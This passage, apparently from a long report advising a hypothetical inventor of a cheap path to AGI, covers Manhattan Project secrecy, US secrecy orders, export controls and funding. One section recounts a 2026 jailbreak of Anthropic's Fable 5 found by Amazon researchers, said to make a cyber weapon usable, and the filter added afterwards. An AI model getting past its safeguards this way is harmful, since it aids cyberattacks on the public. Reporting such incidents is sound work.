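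Szilard meanwhile borrowed $2,000 from a friend and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's group also detected them. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard, Fermi and the physicist Edward Teller met to decide whether to stop publication. Szilard and Teller wanted to stop it. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's decision.

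Joliot's group had just reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi thought there was now no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which was crucial. A chain reaction grows only if

neutrons per fission × share of them that cause another fission > 1

The Columbia physicists estimated that each fission released two neutrons, so more than half of the neutrons would have to split another nucleus for a chain reaction. If each fission released 3.5, as the French later reported, 29 percent would be enough. The true figure is about 2.5, which requires 40 percent.

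On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of one of Joliot's collaborators, cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to record who had been first, but the editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Blackett and John Cockcroft agreed to support the plan in Britain. Niels Bohr doubted that it would work but went along with it. A rival group in Washington that had seen some neutrons also agreed, and the editor of the *Physical Review* was also part of the plan.

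Joliot refused to delay publication. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to such a pact, which seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If the French waited and others published, they might lose the credit and then the money for developing nuclear power, which they expected to come long before any bomb. They also doubted that private manuscripts would stay out of Germany. An American news agency had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the French discovery, so it no longer seemed to be a secret. In his last cable, Joliot wrote that his opinion was "to publish now".

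Columbia then stopped withholding its results as well, partly because of a misunderstanding. Szilard had told a physicist in Illinois about the results and sworn him to secrecy. When Rabi found out that the physicist knew, he concluded that the results had leaked.

The French estimate of the number of neutrons appeared on 22 April. It persuaded George Thomson to warn the British government, and within days three German scientists had written to their own government. The secrecy plan was probably less likely to work than Weart suggests when he says it came "within an inch of success". Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another after the news of fission. Badash (1986) writes in *Nuclear Fission* that the possibility of a terrible bomb was "common knowledge"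 in the United States in 1939. As with the ten inventors in the earlier example, one refusal was enough to release the information, and Szilard could at best have delayed it.

Systematic secrecy began in 1940, and the physicists ran it themselves. In February Szilard held back his paper on how to build a reactor. That spring Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, and lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret. George Pegram, their head of department, asked Fermi to withhold it anyway. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper explaining how a reactor might turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publishing it. The element was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb.

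In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of Turner's process because they had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, had begun writing to journal editors to propose that a committee of physicists read every paper on fission before publication. Authors would keep the credit, because the committee planned to publish the papers eventually with their original dates. Within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

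The benefits of secrecy are hard to measure. German scientists measured carbon themselves, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure for carbon might have changed the course of the war. But Ord notes that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite, a form of carbon, in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans seem to have missed it. German scientists also worked out the plutonium route for themselves by July 1940. And when prominent physicists stopped publishing, Soviet scientists guessed that an American bomb project existed.

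### The Einstein letter

The US Navy had two chances to take up the subject before Roosevelt heard of it. Fermi described the work to a naval committee in the spring of 1939, and nothing came of it. In July Szilard asked the Navy for research money, and an adviser told him there was almost no way to provide it.

Szilard also worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. He and the physicist Eugene Wigner drove to Long Island to ask Albert Einstein, whom Szilard had known in Berlin, to warn the Belgians. The plan changed after Szilard met Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew President Roosevelt and offered to deliver a letter to him. Szilard drafted the letter, dated 2 August 1939, and Einstein signed it. Sachs did not see Roosevelt until October, after war had begun in Europe.

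Roosevelt told an aide to start a government programme. Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) suggests that he may never have read the letter, since Sachs explained its contents in person. The new Advisory Committee on Uranium, under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards, first met on 21 October. The Army's representative told the physicists that it took two wars to find out whether a weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. Wigner politely asked whether the Army could then manage with a smaller budget. The committee promised $6,000 for materials and experiments, and the money arrived the following spring. Nobody in the United States had experimented on a chain reaction in natural uranium since the end of June 1939.

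In early 1940 Szilard tried to put pressure on the government by threatening to publish his reactor paper. Einstein wrote to Sachs that the paper would appear unless somebody held it up, and Sachs passed this on to the White House. The committee met again on 27 April, though an admiral had separately been pressing for a meeting. When Szilard raised secrecy, the admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. The threat may have helped, but Szilard had Einstein's support. The inventor has no such supporter, and a similar threat would probably only frighten people.

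The committee also distrusted the people who understood the subject best. In June 1940 Briggs called together a group of expert advisers and told them at their first meeting that it would be dissolved. He said that if the project failed, Congress might ask why the government had spent so much on the advice of recent immigrants. Army intelligence had advised against employing either Fermi or Szilard on secret work, although both had fled fascist governments. It called Fermi "undoubtedly a Fascist" and Szilard "very pro-German", The New York Review of Books reports.

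### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

In early 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, gave the government something more useful, an estimate of how much uranium a bomb would need.

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, and only 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Most physicists had imagined a bomb that weighed tons. Francis Perrin, in Paris, had published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 if a surrounding layer reflected neutrons. A reaction driven by slow neutrons would also fizzle, because the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had split. Frisch and Peierls considered nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons, which could split enough of the uranium before it flew apart. They estimated that a bomb would need "something like a pound or two" of uranium-235, which an aircraft could carry.

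They sent a secret memorandum to the British government, which set up the MAUD committee to investigate. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 and would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. It thought a plant making ten bombs a year would cost $20 million and the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

These figures were badly wrong. The American plants cost more than 40 times the estimate, and the first bomb was ready in July 1945. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 50 kilograms of uranium-235, though less than half would have been enough. The bomb was about four times as powerful as MAUD had predicted. But a government deciding whether to investigate mainly needed to know whether a bomb would take kilograms or tons of uranium, and the British were right about that.

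The British sent their findings to Washington, where Briggs filed them without showing them to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British project, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told the American physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results, and both men lobbied for a bigger effort. They needed to persuade Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research. Bush had already dismissed appeals from scientists, including Lawrence, because they came outside official channels. Palladium reports that he also disregarded an unofficial copy of the British report and went to Roosevelt only when the official one arrived. Wellerstein gives Oliphant more credit. The two accounts are compatible, since a personal appeal can make an official take a report seriously before it officially arrives.

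Roosevelt approved a much larger programme in October 1941. Ord estimates that the United States spent about $15 million in the three years after the Einstein letter's message reached Roosevelt, and $1.8 billion in the three years after the project gained top priority in September 1942.

### Why one warning moved faster

| Warning | Evidence | Who carried it | Circumstances | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
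| Szilard's patent, 1934–36 | A principle, with no known element | Szilard | Peace | Army refused; navy kept it secret |
| Einstein letter, 1939 | Neutrons from fission, but no reliable size for a bomb | Einstein and Sachs | War in Europe; US neutral | A committee and $6,000 |
| Frisch–Peierls memorandum, 1940 | Estimated size of a bomb | Its two authors | Britain at war | An expert investigation |
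| MAUD report, 1941 | Size, cost and date | Oliphant, then official channels | US still neutral | A far larger American programme |

Einstein's signature and Sachs's friendship with Roosevelt got the 1939 warning to the president, but the Uranium Committee he set up in response spent little money. The physicists had found that uranium released neutrons, but could not yet show that a usable bomb was possible. The British MAUD report later gave the Americans that case, with estimates of the weight of uranium needed, the cost and the date a bomb could be ready. But Lyman Briggs, the committee's chairman, kept the report in his files, and someone still had to bring it to the attention of others.

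War also influenced how governments responded. Britain was fighting Germany when Frisch and Peierls wrote, so a weapon was worth investigating even if it probably would not be ready in time. But the United States was neutral both when Roosevelt set up the weak committee and when he approved the large programme. By 1941 it was much closer to joining the war, so the better calculation cannot fully explain the change. Four cases are too few to separate the causes clearly.

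### How the scientists lost control

In his letter to Roosevelt, Szilard warned about Germany but also asked for faster American research. That request is open to the objection that the scientists helped create the weapon they feared and then had no say in its use.

The charge fits Frisch and Peierls better than Szilard. Wellerstein doubts that the Einstein letter made much difference to when the bomb was built, because some other office would soon have started a similar committee, and the real push came from Britain. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum led to that push. Frisch and Peierls feared a German bomb, and in 1940 they could not know that Germany would fall far behind. The Americans used the bomb against Japan, after Germany had surrendered.

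Once Roosevelt took the bomb seriously, he reserved decisions about its use for himself and a small group of politicians, officials and military men. Bush told the scientists not to discuss policy. Szilard, who worked on reactors in Chicago, objected so often to how the Army ran the project that its director, General Leslie Groves, put him under surveillance and considered locking him up.

Szilard's views changed during the war. In January 1944 he wrote to Bush that governments were unlikely to agree to control uranium unless atomic bombs were used in the war and the public understood their power, according to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*. After Germany surrendered, he tried to prevent the bomb's use. He got an appointment at the White House, but an aide sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who disliked his manner and his wish to take part in policy. In July 1945 Szilard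 and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb without first giving Japan full surrender terms and a chance to accept them, but it never reached Truman.

Bohr had better access to leaders but also failed to change policy. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, hoping to prevent an arms race. Churchill rejected the idea. Roosevelt told Bohr he agreed, but a month later he and Churchill decided to keep the project secret and put Bohr under surveillance.

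### The lessons people draw

Katja Grace studied Szilard for MIRI because people had cited him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and successfully reduced the risk. According to MIRI's *New report*, she concluded that Szilard predicted the bomb remarkably well, but that his patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor interested the military. She found that his other efforts at secrecy worked better and probably slowed the German project, though this may not have mattered, because Germany was far behind for other reasons. Wellerstein likewise considers the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution. Its organisers expected the secrecy to be temporary, but it grew into a permanent government system.

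In a report that Langosco (2022) quotes and reviews in *Linkpost*, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude that to affect decisions reliably "you must yourself be the decision-maker". Szilard and Bohr had expertise, good arguments and access to powerful people, but still failed. Langosco accepts only the weaker claim that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they are dealing with.

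The weaker version seems right. Szilard was never a decision-maker, yet he got several important papers withheld from publication, and after the war he campaigned successfully for civilian control of atomic energy. Bush, who had about as much decision-making power as a scientist could get, lobbied for international control of the bomb and failed too. A commenter on Langosco's post pointed out that officials regarded the physicists as experts on building the bomb, not on using it. The commenter added that scientists had succeeded elsewhere when governments' interests were closer to the scientists' own, for example with the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals.

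Ord blames the politicians more. He calls shutting the scientists out of policy a large mistake, because they did much of the best thinking about atomic weapons and the politicians spent so little time on the subject. He suggests that the government could have commissioned written advice from them without promising to follow it. The inventor might therefore ask for a way to give further advice before explaining the method, while the official still needs that explanation. The official may agree and later ignore the advice, as Roosevelt did with Bohr.

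Ord also takes a lesson from Soviet spying. The Soviets had a summary of the MAUD report by September 1941, at about the same time as American scientists. He estimates that even an AI project as secure as the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within two months to two years. A project that left safety until just before the end would therefore have little time to work on it before others caught up. He thinks research on controlling AI has to happen alongside research on making it more capable. The inventor should also assume that a method shared with a government will eventually reach others.

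One of the most valuable secrets was that a bomb was possible. Governments did not want to spend a fortune on something that might never work, and Hiroshima removed that doubt for the Soviet Union. The inventor's results page could likewise remove doubt that a cheap path to AGI exists.

Ord sees a similarity with AI: before either technology had been built, some researchers expected it to change the world. But the bomb was a weapon that governments built during a total war. AI has many other uses, and companies or open academic groups may develop it, so he hopes the arms race need not repeat itself. He thinks the history can warn of dangers but is not a detailed guide to what will happen with AI.

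The inventor's large run would also cost far less than the bomb, at $2.5 million. The American programme cost about $30 billion in 2016 dollars and employed some 125,000 people at its peak. The physicists could not have built a bomb without a government, and a government that controlled the factories could control the bomb. If the inventor's method works, a government that learns of it gains much less control than Roosevelt had, because many other people could afford to use it.

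The inventor also can't make an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls calculation, because nobody has a formula for how large or well trained a model must be to become AGI. Frisch and Peierls could use what they knew about neutrons and nuclei to estimate how much uranium would explode. The inventor's results from small models don't settle how large a model is needed, just as Szilard's detection of neutrons didn't settle how much uranium a bomb would need.

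## What a government can do once it has been told

Two kinds of legal restriction could apply to an inventor in the United States who has warned the government. A secrecy order forbids a patent applicant to disclose an invention. Export controls limit who may receive sensitive technology, and the limits cover some people inside the country. Both restrict who learns the method, but neither would by itself stop the inventor from training the 100-billion-parameter model in private.

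### Secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office screens new patent applications and shows the defence agencies any that might harm national security if published. If the head of one of these agencies thinks disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the applicant to keep the invention secret. It cannot grant the patent while the order lasts. A Patent Office notice in the Federal Register (2025) restates this rule.

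*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), by the House Committee on Government Operations, is the fullest public account of the system. The committee found that an agency needed only an opinion to get an order, whereas officials classifying the government's own documents had to expect actual damage. The heads of the defence agencies had delegated the decision to officials far below them. The criteria for these decisions are still not public, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

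An order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it any number of times. During a national emergency, orders continue until six months after the emergency ends. The emergency President Truman declared in December 1950 kept orders in force without review until March 1979.

Anyone who wilfully discloses an invention under a secrecy order faces a fine of $10,000, two years in prison, or both. Withdrawing the patent application doesn't lift the order, because the order covers the invention itself. The applicant can appeal to the agency that asked for the order and then to the Secretary of Commerce. When the committee reported, no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate.

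At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Agencies had obtained 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. The Navy and Air Force obtained 281 of the 356. *Your patent sucks*, a video about secrecy orders, gives a later total of 6,543. Most orders cover work that the government paid for or has an interest in. The Patent Office calls the others "John Doe" orders. It imposed 25 of these in fiscal 2023 and none in 2024, and *Your patent sucks* reports 18 in 2025.

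The Patent Office receives about 600,000 applications a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), so roughly one in 33,000 receives a John Doe order. The inventor's risk would be higher, since most applications have nothing to do with security, but nobody outside the agencies can say by how much.

### Whether an AI training method is patentable

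US law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, which include bare mathematical formulas. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court held that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. In 2025 a federal appeals court applied this rule to AI in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, rejecting patents that merely used standard machine learning to schedule television broadcasts.

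The inventor has a better case, because the method improves training itself. Later in 2025, in *Ex parte Desjardins*, a Patent Office panel ruled that a way of training a model on new tasks without losing its performance on old ones was eligible for a patent. A specific procedure that cuts training compute a hundredfold looks more like that method than like television scheduling. To be patented, it would still have to be new and not obvious.

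A patent is a poor way to keep the method secret. The application has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to use it, and the Patent Office normally publishes it after 18 months. An applicant who files only in the United States can ask the office not to publish the application, but the patent still becomes public when it is granted.

The government can also impose a secrecy order long before anyone decides whether the invention deserves a patent. The Act lets an applicant claim compensation for damage caused by the order and for the government's use of the invention only after the Patent Office has said that it would grant a patent if the order did not exist. If an examiner decided that the training method was an abstract idea and therefore unpatentable, the inventor could be forbidden to talk about it and have no claim under the Act.

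Even people with patentable inventions rarely got paid. The House committee counted 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand secrecy orders, and the department had rejected ten. Large companies did better. For example, International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million in 1961 for the government's past use of a radar invention that was under a secrecy order from 1941 to 1945.

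The Patent Office cannot impose a secrecy order if the inventor files no patent application. The government also cannot ordinarily classify private research unless it owns or controls the information or the research was done for it. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons, which the Atomic Energy Act covers no matter who came up with it. No such law exists for AI. An inventor who takes a government research contract may lose this protection against classification, because the contract can give the government an interest in the work.

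### The 1978 cryptography cases

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied, through an affiliated foundation, for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later Davida received a secrecy order by letter. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the letter did not say why the order was issued, when it would end or how to appeal it.

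That same October, Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle applied to patent the Phasorphone, a cheap voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radio. They also got an unexplained order in April 1978 and had to ask their patent attorneys who was behind it, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had requested both orders.

The inventors protested, and newspapers covered both cases. The government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, told the journal *Science* that the Davida order was a bureaucratic error by middle managers, because the material had already been published. Inman then had a higher-level committee review such requests.

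Inman had personally approved the Nicolai order. According to a declassified NSA history quoted by Schneier on Security (2021), the agency's research and communications security directorates both opposed secrecy. One senior official argued that it was too late to hide the techniques Nicolai had combined, because they were already public and well known. The operations directorate wanted the order anyway. Inman's rule was to "err on the side of national security" when his experts disagreed.

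Inman also said that nobody would have considered a secrecy order if Davida had published in an academic journal instead of seeking a patent. The NSA had no power over private research except through patent and export law, and he wanted it to have more. But the researchers and the agency settled on a voluntary system, which a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators began working out with the NSA's chief lawyer in 1980. The agency would invite authors to send it papers on cryptography when they submitted them to journals, and would suggest changes, with reasons where possible. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser, but nobody had to take part or accept the advice.

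Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the plan. He thought it could lead to compulsory review, and that officials would struggle to separate basic research from knowledge about real code systems. But by 1982 the NSA had objected to only two of the roughly 46 papers it had reviewed, and it settled both objections to the authors' satisfaction. Its biggest remaining worry was that a "blockbuster" paper with a radical breakthrough might slip through.

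A paper on the inventor's method would be of that sort. But AI has no equivalent arrangement, and copying the one for cryptography would be difficult. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and one agency that understood the subject thoroughly. Wallerstein doubted that other fields met these conditions. AI has far more researchers, and a reviewer can't easily tell from a paper on training whether the method will still work in a model 100 times larger.

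### Export controls

The Export Administration Regulations, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cover technical information and source code as well as goods. Emailing code to somebody abroad is an export, and so is releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States. The rules call the second case a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that US citizens and lawful residents don't count as foreign for this purpose. If the university researcher who repeats the inventor's experiment has an Indian doctoral student, showing the student the code in Ohio counts as exporting it to India.

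An export needs a licence only if a rule requires one for that technology, destination, recipient or use. The control list seems to have no entry for a general way of training language models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule covering the weights of the largest closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. That rule would not have covered the weights from the inventor's much smaller training run anyway. An uncontrolled method can go to most countries without a licence. Sanctions and military uses are exceptions, so the inventor needs legal advice before sending code abroad.

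Export regulations generally don't cover material that is freely available to the public. By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying export rules to publications was unconstitutional, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories. As a result, an inventor might need a licence to email code to one colleague in China but not to post it publicly, even though posting it would spread it far more widely.

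BIS can also quickly require one company or person to get a licence for particular exports by sending an "is informed" letter. It has often used these letters to stop chip firms from supplying certain Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government does not make the letters public. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one to cut off access to an AI model for the first time.

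### The controls on Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their software. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks.

Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company after a dispute over the military use of its models. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier version of Mythos, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

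Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. Amazon sells competing AI services but is also one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those of other companies. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

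On 12 June officials spent hours asking Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model anywhere in the world. The company could not check its users' nationalities, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

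In the government's defense, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and that the administration had acted reluctantly. Fortune (2026) reported that White House officials also called the controls a last resort. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the bar Mythos had set. When asked about Jassy's call at a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered, "It wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had made its own assessment of the risk.

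Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws. In Anthropic's later tests, much weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was far out of proportion. Anthropic was defending its own product, but Sacks's description needs more support than the government has publicly offered. Officials may have had other evidence, and their distrust of Anthropic's growing list of Mythos users did not depend on the jailbreak.

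The law was also uncertain. Lutnick's letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. BIS had advised companies three times since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the new position novel. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, most clearly for a model's weights. That matters to the inventor, who would be sending people code or weights, not just a model's answers.

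Much of the criticism was about the process. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary government review of new models. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what standards and evidence he had used and what would get the controls lifted. Kessler later said that such a letter did not need the approval of the other departments that review export licences. Rasser argued in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that the country had no trusted, standard way to judge a model's security risks and no proportionate remedies.

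According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get round the safeguards, which security experts said might be impossible. On 26 June Lutnick let about 100 vetted American companies and public bodies use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, as it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments. A customer with developers in Canada had sued over the controls but dropped the case once access returned, so no court decided whether the controls were legal.

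The inventor's warning is unlikely to work as fast as Jassy's did, because Jassy could reach the Treasury Secretary in an afternoon and was describing a product already on sale. But if officials did act against the inventor, they might do so just as abruptly. Anthropic needed 18 days to get the controls lifted, even though it had lawyers and could send senior engineers to Washington within two days.

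### Britain and the EU

The British patent office can forbid publication of a patent application that might endanger national security or public safety, which is a broader test than the American one. Breaking such an order is punishable by up to two years in prison. British residents also need permission to apply for a patent abroad before applying at home if the application covers military technology or anything else that might endanger national security or the public. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can review and block the sale or licensing of sensitive assets, including ideas and techniques, so they could intervene if the inventor sold the method.

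The EU leaves secrecy orders to its member states, and several have them. Both Britain and the EU treat emailing controlled technology abroad as an export, but neither has a general rule like the American one on sharing it with foreigners inside the country. The European Commission can require a company to withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model from the market, but it has no comparable power over an unpublished idea.

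### What the inventor should do about it

| What the inventor does | Likely effect under US law |
|---|---|
| Keeps the method private | None |
| Files a patent application | The Patent Office may impose a secrecy order |
| Files first in another country | Needs a licence if the invention was made in the US |
| Emails the code abroad | An export, which may need a licence |
| Shows the code to a foreign national in the US | A deemed export, which may need a licence |
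| Takes a government research contract | The government may gain the power to classify the work |

The inventor should talk to a lawyer before doing anything in the table except keeping quiet. Patents and export controls are separate specialities, so this may take two lawyers. Five hours of advice at an assumed $600 an hour would cost $3,000, less than a quarter of the $13,500 for the tests at 3 billion parameters. The inventor does not need to explain how the invention works, because a lawyer can advise on most of this knowing only that it is a cheaper way to train language models.

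The inventor should keep a dated record of who received what, which country each person was in, and whether they were a foreign national. Letters to officials should state that no government money paid for the work and that the inventor has not applied for a patent, if both are true. Any page with technical details should be labeled as confidential business information. The label doesn't guarantee secrecy, but it helps an agency justify withholding the page if a journalist requests it.

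If an official calls with a demand, the inventor should ask for it in writing, along with the law it relies on, because a request and an order have different consequences. Later in June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted organisations, and OpenAI agreed, although it had received no order. The inventor can also agree to such a request, but should know that it is not an order. If an order arrives, the safest course is to obey it while a lawyer challenges it.

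The government might also want the method for itself. It used the radar inventions it had kept secret during the Second World War, whereas the British navy only filed away Szilard's secret patent. In 1980 the NSA decided that publishing the results of two proposed cryptography projects could harm national security, and it offered to fund the research itself. Leonard Adleman, who had proposed one of the projects, told *Science* that he would refuse the money because he did not know what would happen if the agency classified his work and he objected.

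There is some reason to expect the same with AI. In June 2026 Trump told military and intelligence agencies to adopt it faster, and the NSA reportedly kept its own access to Mythos despite the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, as Lau and colleagues note. The June controls were meant to keep a powerful model away from foreigners, not to stop the United States from having one. An official who believes the inventor may therefore conclude that the country needs the method before China gets it. If the method cut the computation needed a hundredfold, a training run the size of Grok 4's would be equivalent to one of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations by the standard method.

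The inventor can lower this risk by withholding the method until officials state in writing who will see it and what they may do with it, though national security agencies might not keep to those terms.

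## Funding terms that can restrain the work

The inventor can probably afford the early tests but not the $2.5 million run. Whoever funds that run can insist on outside review before the large model exists. Few AI funders ask for this, and some kinds of funder push for speed or publicity instead.

### What each kind of money demands

| Source | Publication | Speed | Ownership | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
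| Own savings | None | The inventor decides | The inventor keeps everything | Nobody else has a say |
| Philanthropic grant | Usually a public listing, which some funders waive | Weeks or months for a decision, then progress reports | Usually stays with the inventor | The funder can withhold later payments |
| Government research grant | Usually papers, often data | Slow decision, fixed project period | In the US, the recipient can usually keep patents and the government gets a free licence | The agency's rules apply |
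| Venture capital | None, though start-ups need publicity to raise more | Fast growth | Investors own part of the company that owns the method | Board seats and vetoes |
| AI company | The company decides | As fast as its rivals | The company normally wants to buy or license the method | The company decides |

If an inventor spends only their own money, nobody can tell them to stop. Many programmers could afford the $15,150 for tests at all four model sizes and the $3,000 for legal advice, but the large run costs nearly 140 times as much. A loan from a friend, like the $2,000 that paid for Szilard's radium, leaves the borrower almost as free.

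Government research grants are poorly suited to a secret training method because agencies generally expect researchers to publish their results. A government contract may allow more secrecy, but the government could then classify the work.

A venture capital fund normally has about ten years to return money to its investors, so it needs companies that grow quickly. Suppose a fund pays $3.5 million for a fifth of the inventor's company and a board seat. If outside reviewers then advise against the large run, the fund's shares may become worthless, and its director will vote on whether to follow the advice. A charity that gave the same sum would not expect it back.

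An AI company could pay most easily. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, more than 50,000 times the cost of the large run. But a company that rich can also test the method without the inventor, so its reason to accept conditions ends once it learns how the method works.

### What AI safety funders say about dangerous proposals

For years the Long-Term Future Fund was the obvious funder for an individual with an unusual idea about AI safety. According to EA Funds, the charity that ran it, the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. It closed in August 2026, and EA Funds launched a replacement, the *Transformative AI Fund*, which accepts applications from individuals at any time and typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000. EA Funds doesn't expect to make any grant above about $1 million for the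 foreseeable future.

Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) offers grants of $10,000 to over $300,000, with decisions 8 to 12 weeks after each quarterly deadline. It funds work on only four subjects, including automating research and forecasting. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered up to $5 million, enough for the large run, but closed to new applicants that year. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, set a high bar for new model architectures and wanted them to be easier to understand, not cheaper to train. The UK AI Security Institute funds alignment research through the Alignment Project. It announced the first 60 projects in February 2026, when total funding was £27 million.

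The calls for proposals from EA Funds, Foresight and Open Philanthropy have no rule about work that would make AI more capable, or about ideas too dangerous to put in an application. Their stated subjects still exclude some of this work, because a request for $2.5 million to train a much stronger model would be hard to present as safety research. A request for a few tens of thousands of dollars to test whether cheap training would make laws based on compute thresholds ineffective would fit much better, and EA Funds says it supports demonstration projects.

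Applying for funding can reveal the method. Foresight sends promising proposals to technical advisers, although it promises to respect confidentiality in its public communications. EA Funds will leave a grant out of its public database if it agrees with the recipient that the work needs privacy. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* describes a platform that shows projects to many funders and accepts public comments. An inventor could safely send any of these funders the one-page summary of results, provided it stays off the public platform, but should ask who will read the rest of the application before writing it.

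There seems to be no public record of an AI safety funder receiving a private claim to a path to AGI and paying someone to test it. The closest examples are discouraging. When announcing the winners, the organiser of one small-grants competition told the other applicants that a few of them had "LLM psychosis" and should get help. In 2022 an entrant for an FTX Future Fund prize submitted a book manuscript arguing that AGI would come from research on tiny living machines. Forum readers voted the entry down and explained the prize's rules. The fund collapsed with its parent company, a cryptocurrency exchange, before the contest closed.

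### Grants that depend on a review

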